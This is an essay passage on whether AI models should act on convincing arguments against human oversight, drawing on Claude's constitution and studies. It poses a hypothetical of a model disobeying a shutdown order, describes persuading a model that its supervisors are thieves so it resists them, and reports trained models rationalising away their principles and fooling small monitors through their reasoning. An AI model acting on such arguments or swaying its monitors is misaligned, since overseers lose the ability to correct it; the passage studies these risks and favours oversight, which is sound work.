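They also point out that imperfect training could give Claude harmful values or mistaken views. Arguments based on those values might then seem sound to Claude, however carefully it reasoned. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* argues that developers are far from able to create a model that would reach the same moral conclusions as humans after long reflection. If so, a model's confidence after long thought would be a poor reason to remove human checks.

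The drawback is that the model will also refuse to act on correct arguments. Suppose a model manages a hospital's drug supplies, and its supervisors order it to shut down because they have misread an alarm. It works out their mistake and explains it, but they don't read the explanation in time. If it shuts down as ordered, patients may go without medicine. Askell and colleagues accept that rigid rules can lead to poor outcomes, and they present the priority on oversight as suited to the current period of AI development.

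The case for holding firm could weaken if models became more reliable at judging arguments. If a model accepted only one wrong argument for every 100 right ones, holding firm would usually do more harm than good. But the model's confidence wouldn't establish its error rate, so people would have to measure it, including on arguments designed to fool the model.

A firm rule can also depend on a belief that the model might reason itself into. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* points out that the limits on how Claude may resist Anthropic don't apply in the same way if Claude has strong reason to believe that someone has stolen it and is running it illegally. The exception seems sensible, since a thief isn't a legitimate supervisor. But someone who wants Claude to resist its real supervisors could then try to convince it that those supervisors are thieves.

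### Believing an argument without acting on it

The constitution's rule about oversight restricts what Claude does, but Claude can still be confident that an argument is right. Scott Alexander's policy for people goes further, because in some subjects he treats a convincing argument as no evidence. A model can instead raise its credence as far as the argument justifies, tell the people who oversee it, and still not act alone.

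Suppose a model monitoring a power station comes to believe there is a 40% chance that the operators are hiding a dangerous fault. It can report that estimate and its reasons without taking control of the plant. The model can't inspect the equipment, but a regulator might be able to. If the model had kept its estimate near zero because the conclusion was drastic, the regulator would have missed a useful warning.

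Requiring the model to reject every argument it mustn't act on would also encourage motivated reasoning. The model would have to find a flaw even where there was none, much as Howe and Carroll's models had to find reasons to ignore their principles. A model is more honest if it admits that it can't refute an argument and still declines to act on it.

Outsiders can also check an act without first deciding whether the argument for it is sound. Howe and Carroll used a small model to monitor whether the trained models had followed their principles. It sometimes correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the principles and the final answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. This happened more often as training went on. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. Developers who rely on small monitors could have them judge each answer before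 and after seeing the reasoning, and have a stronger model review any case where the verdict changes.
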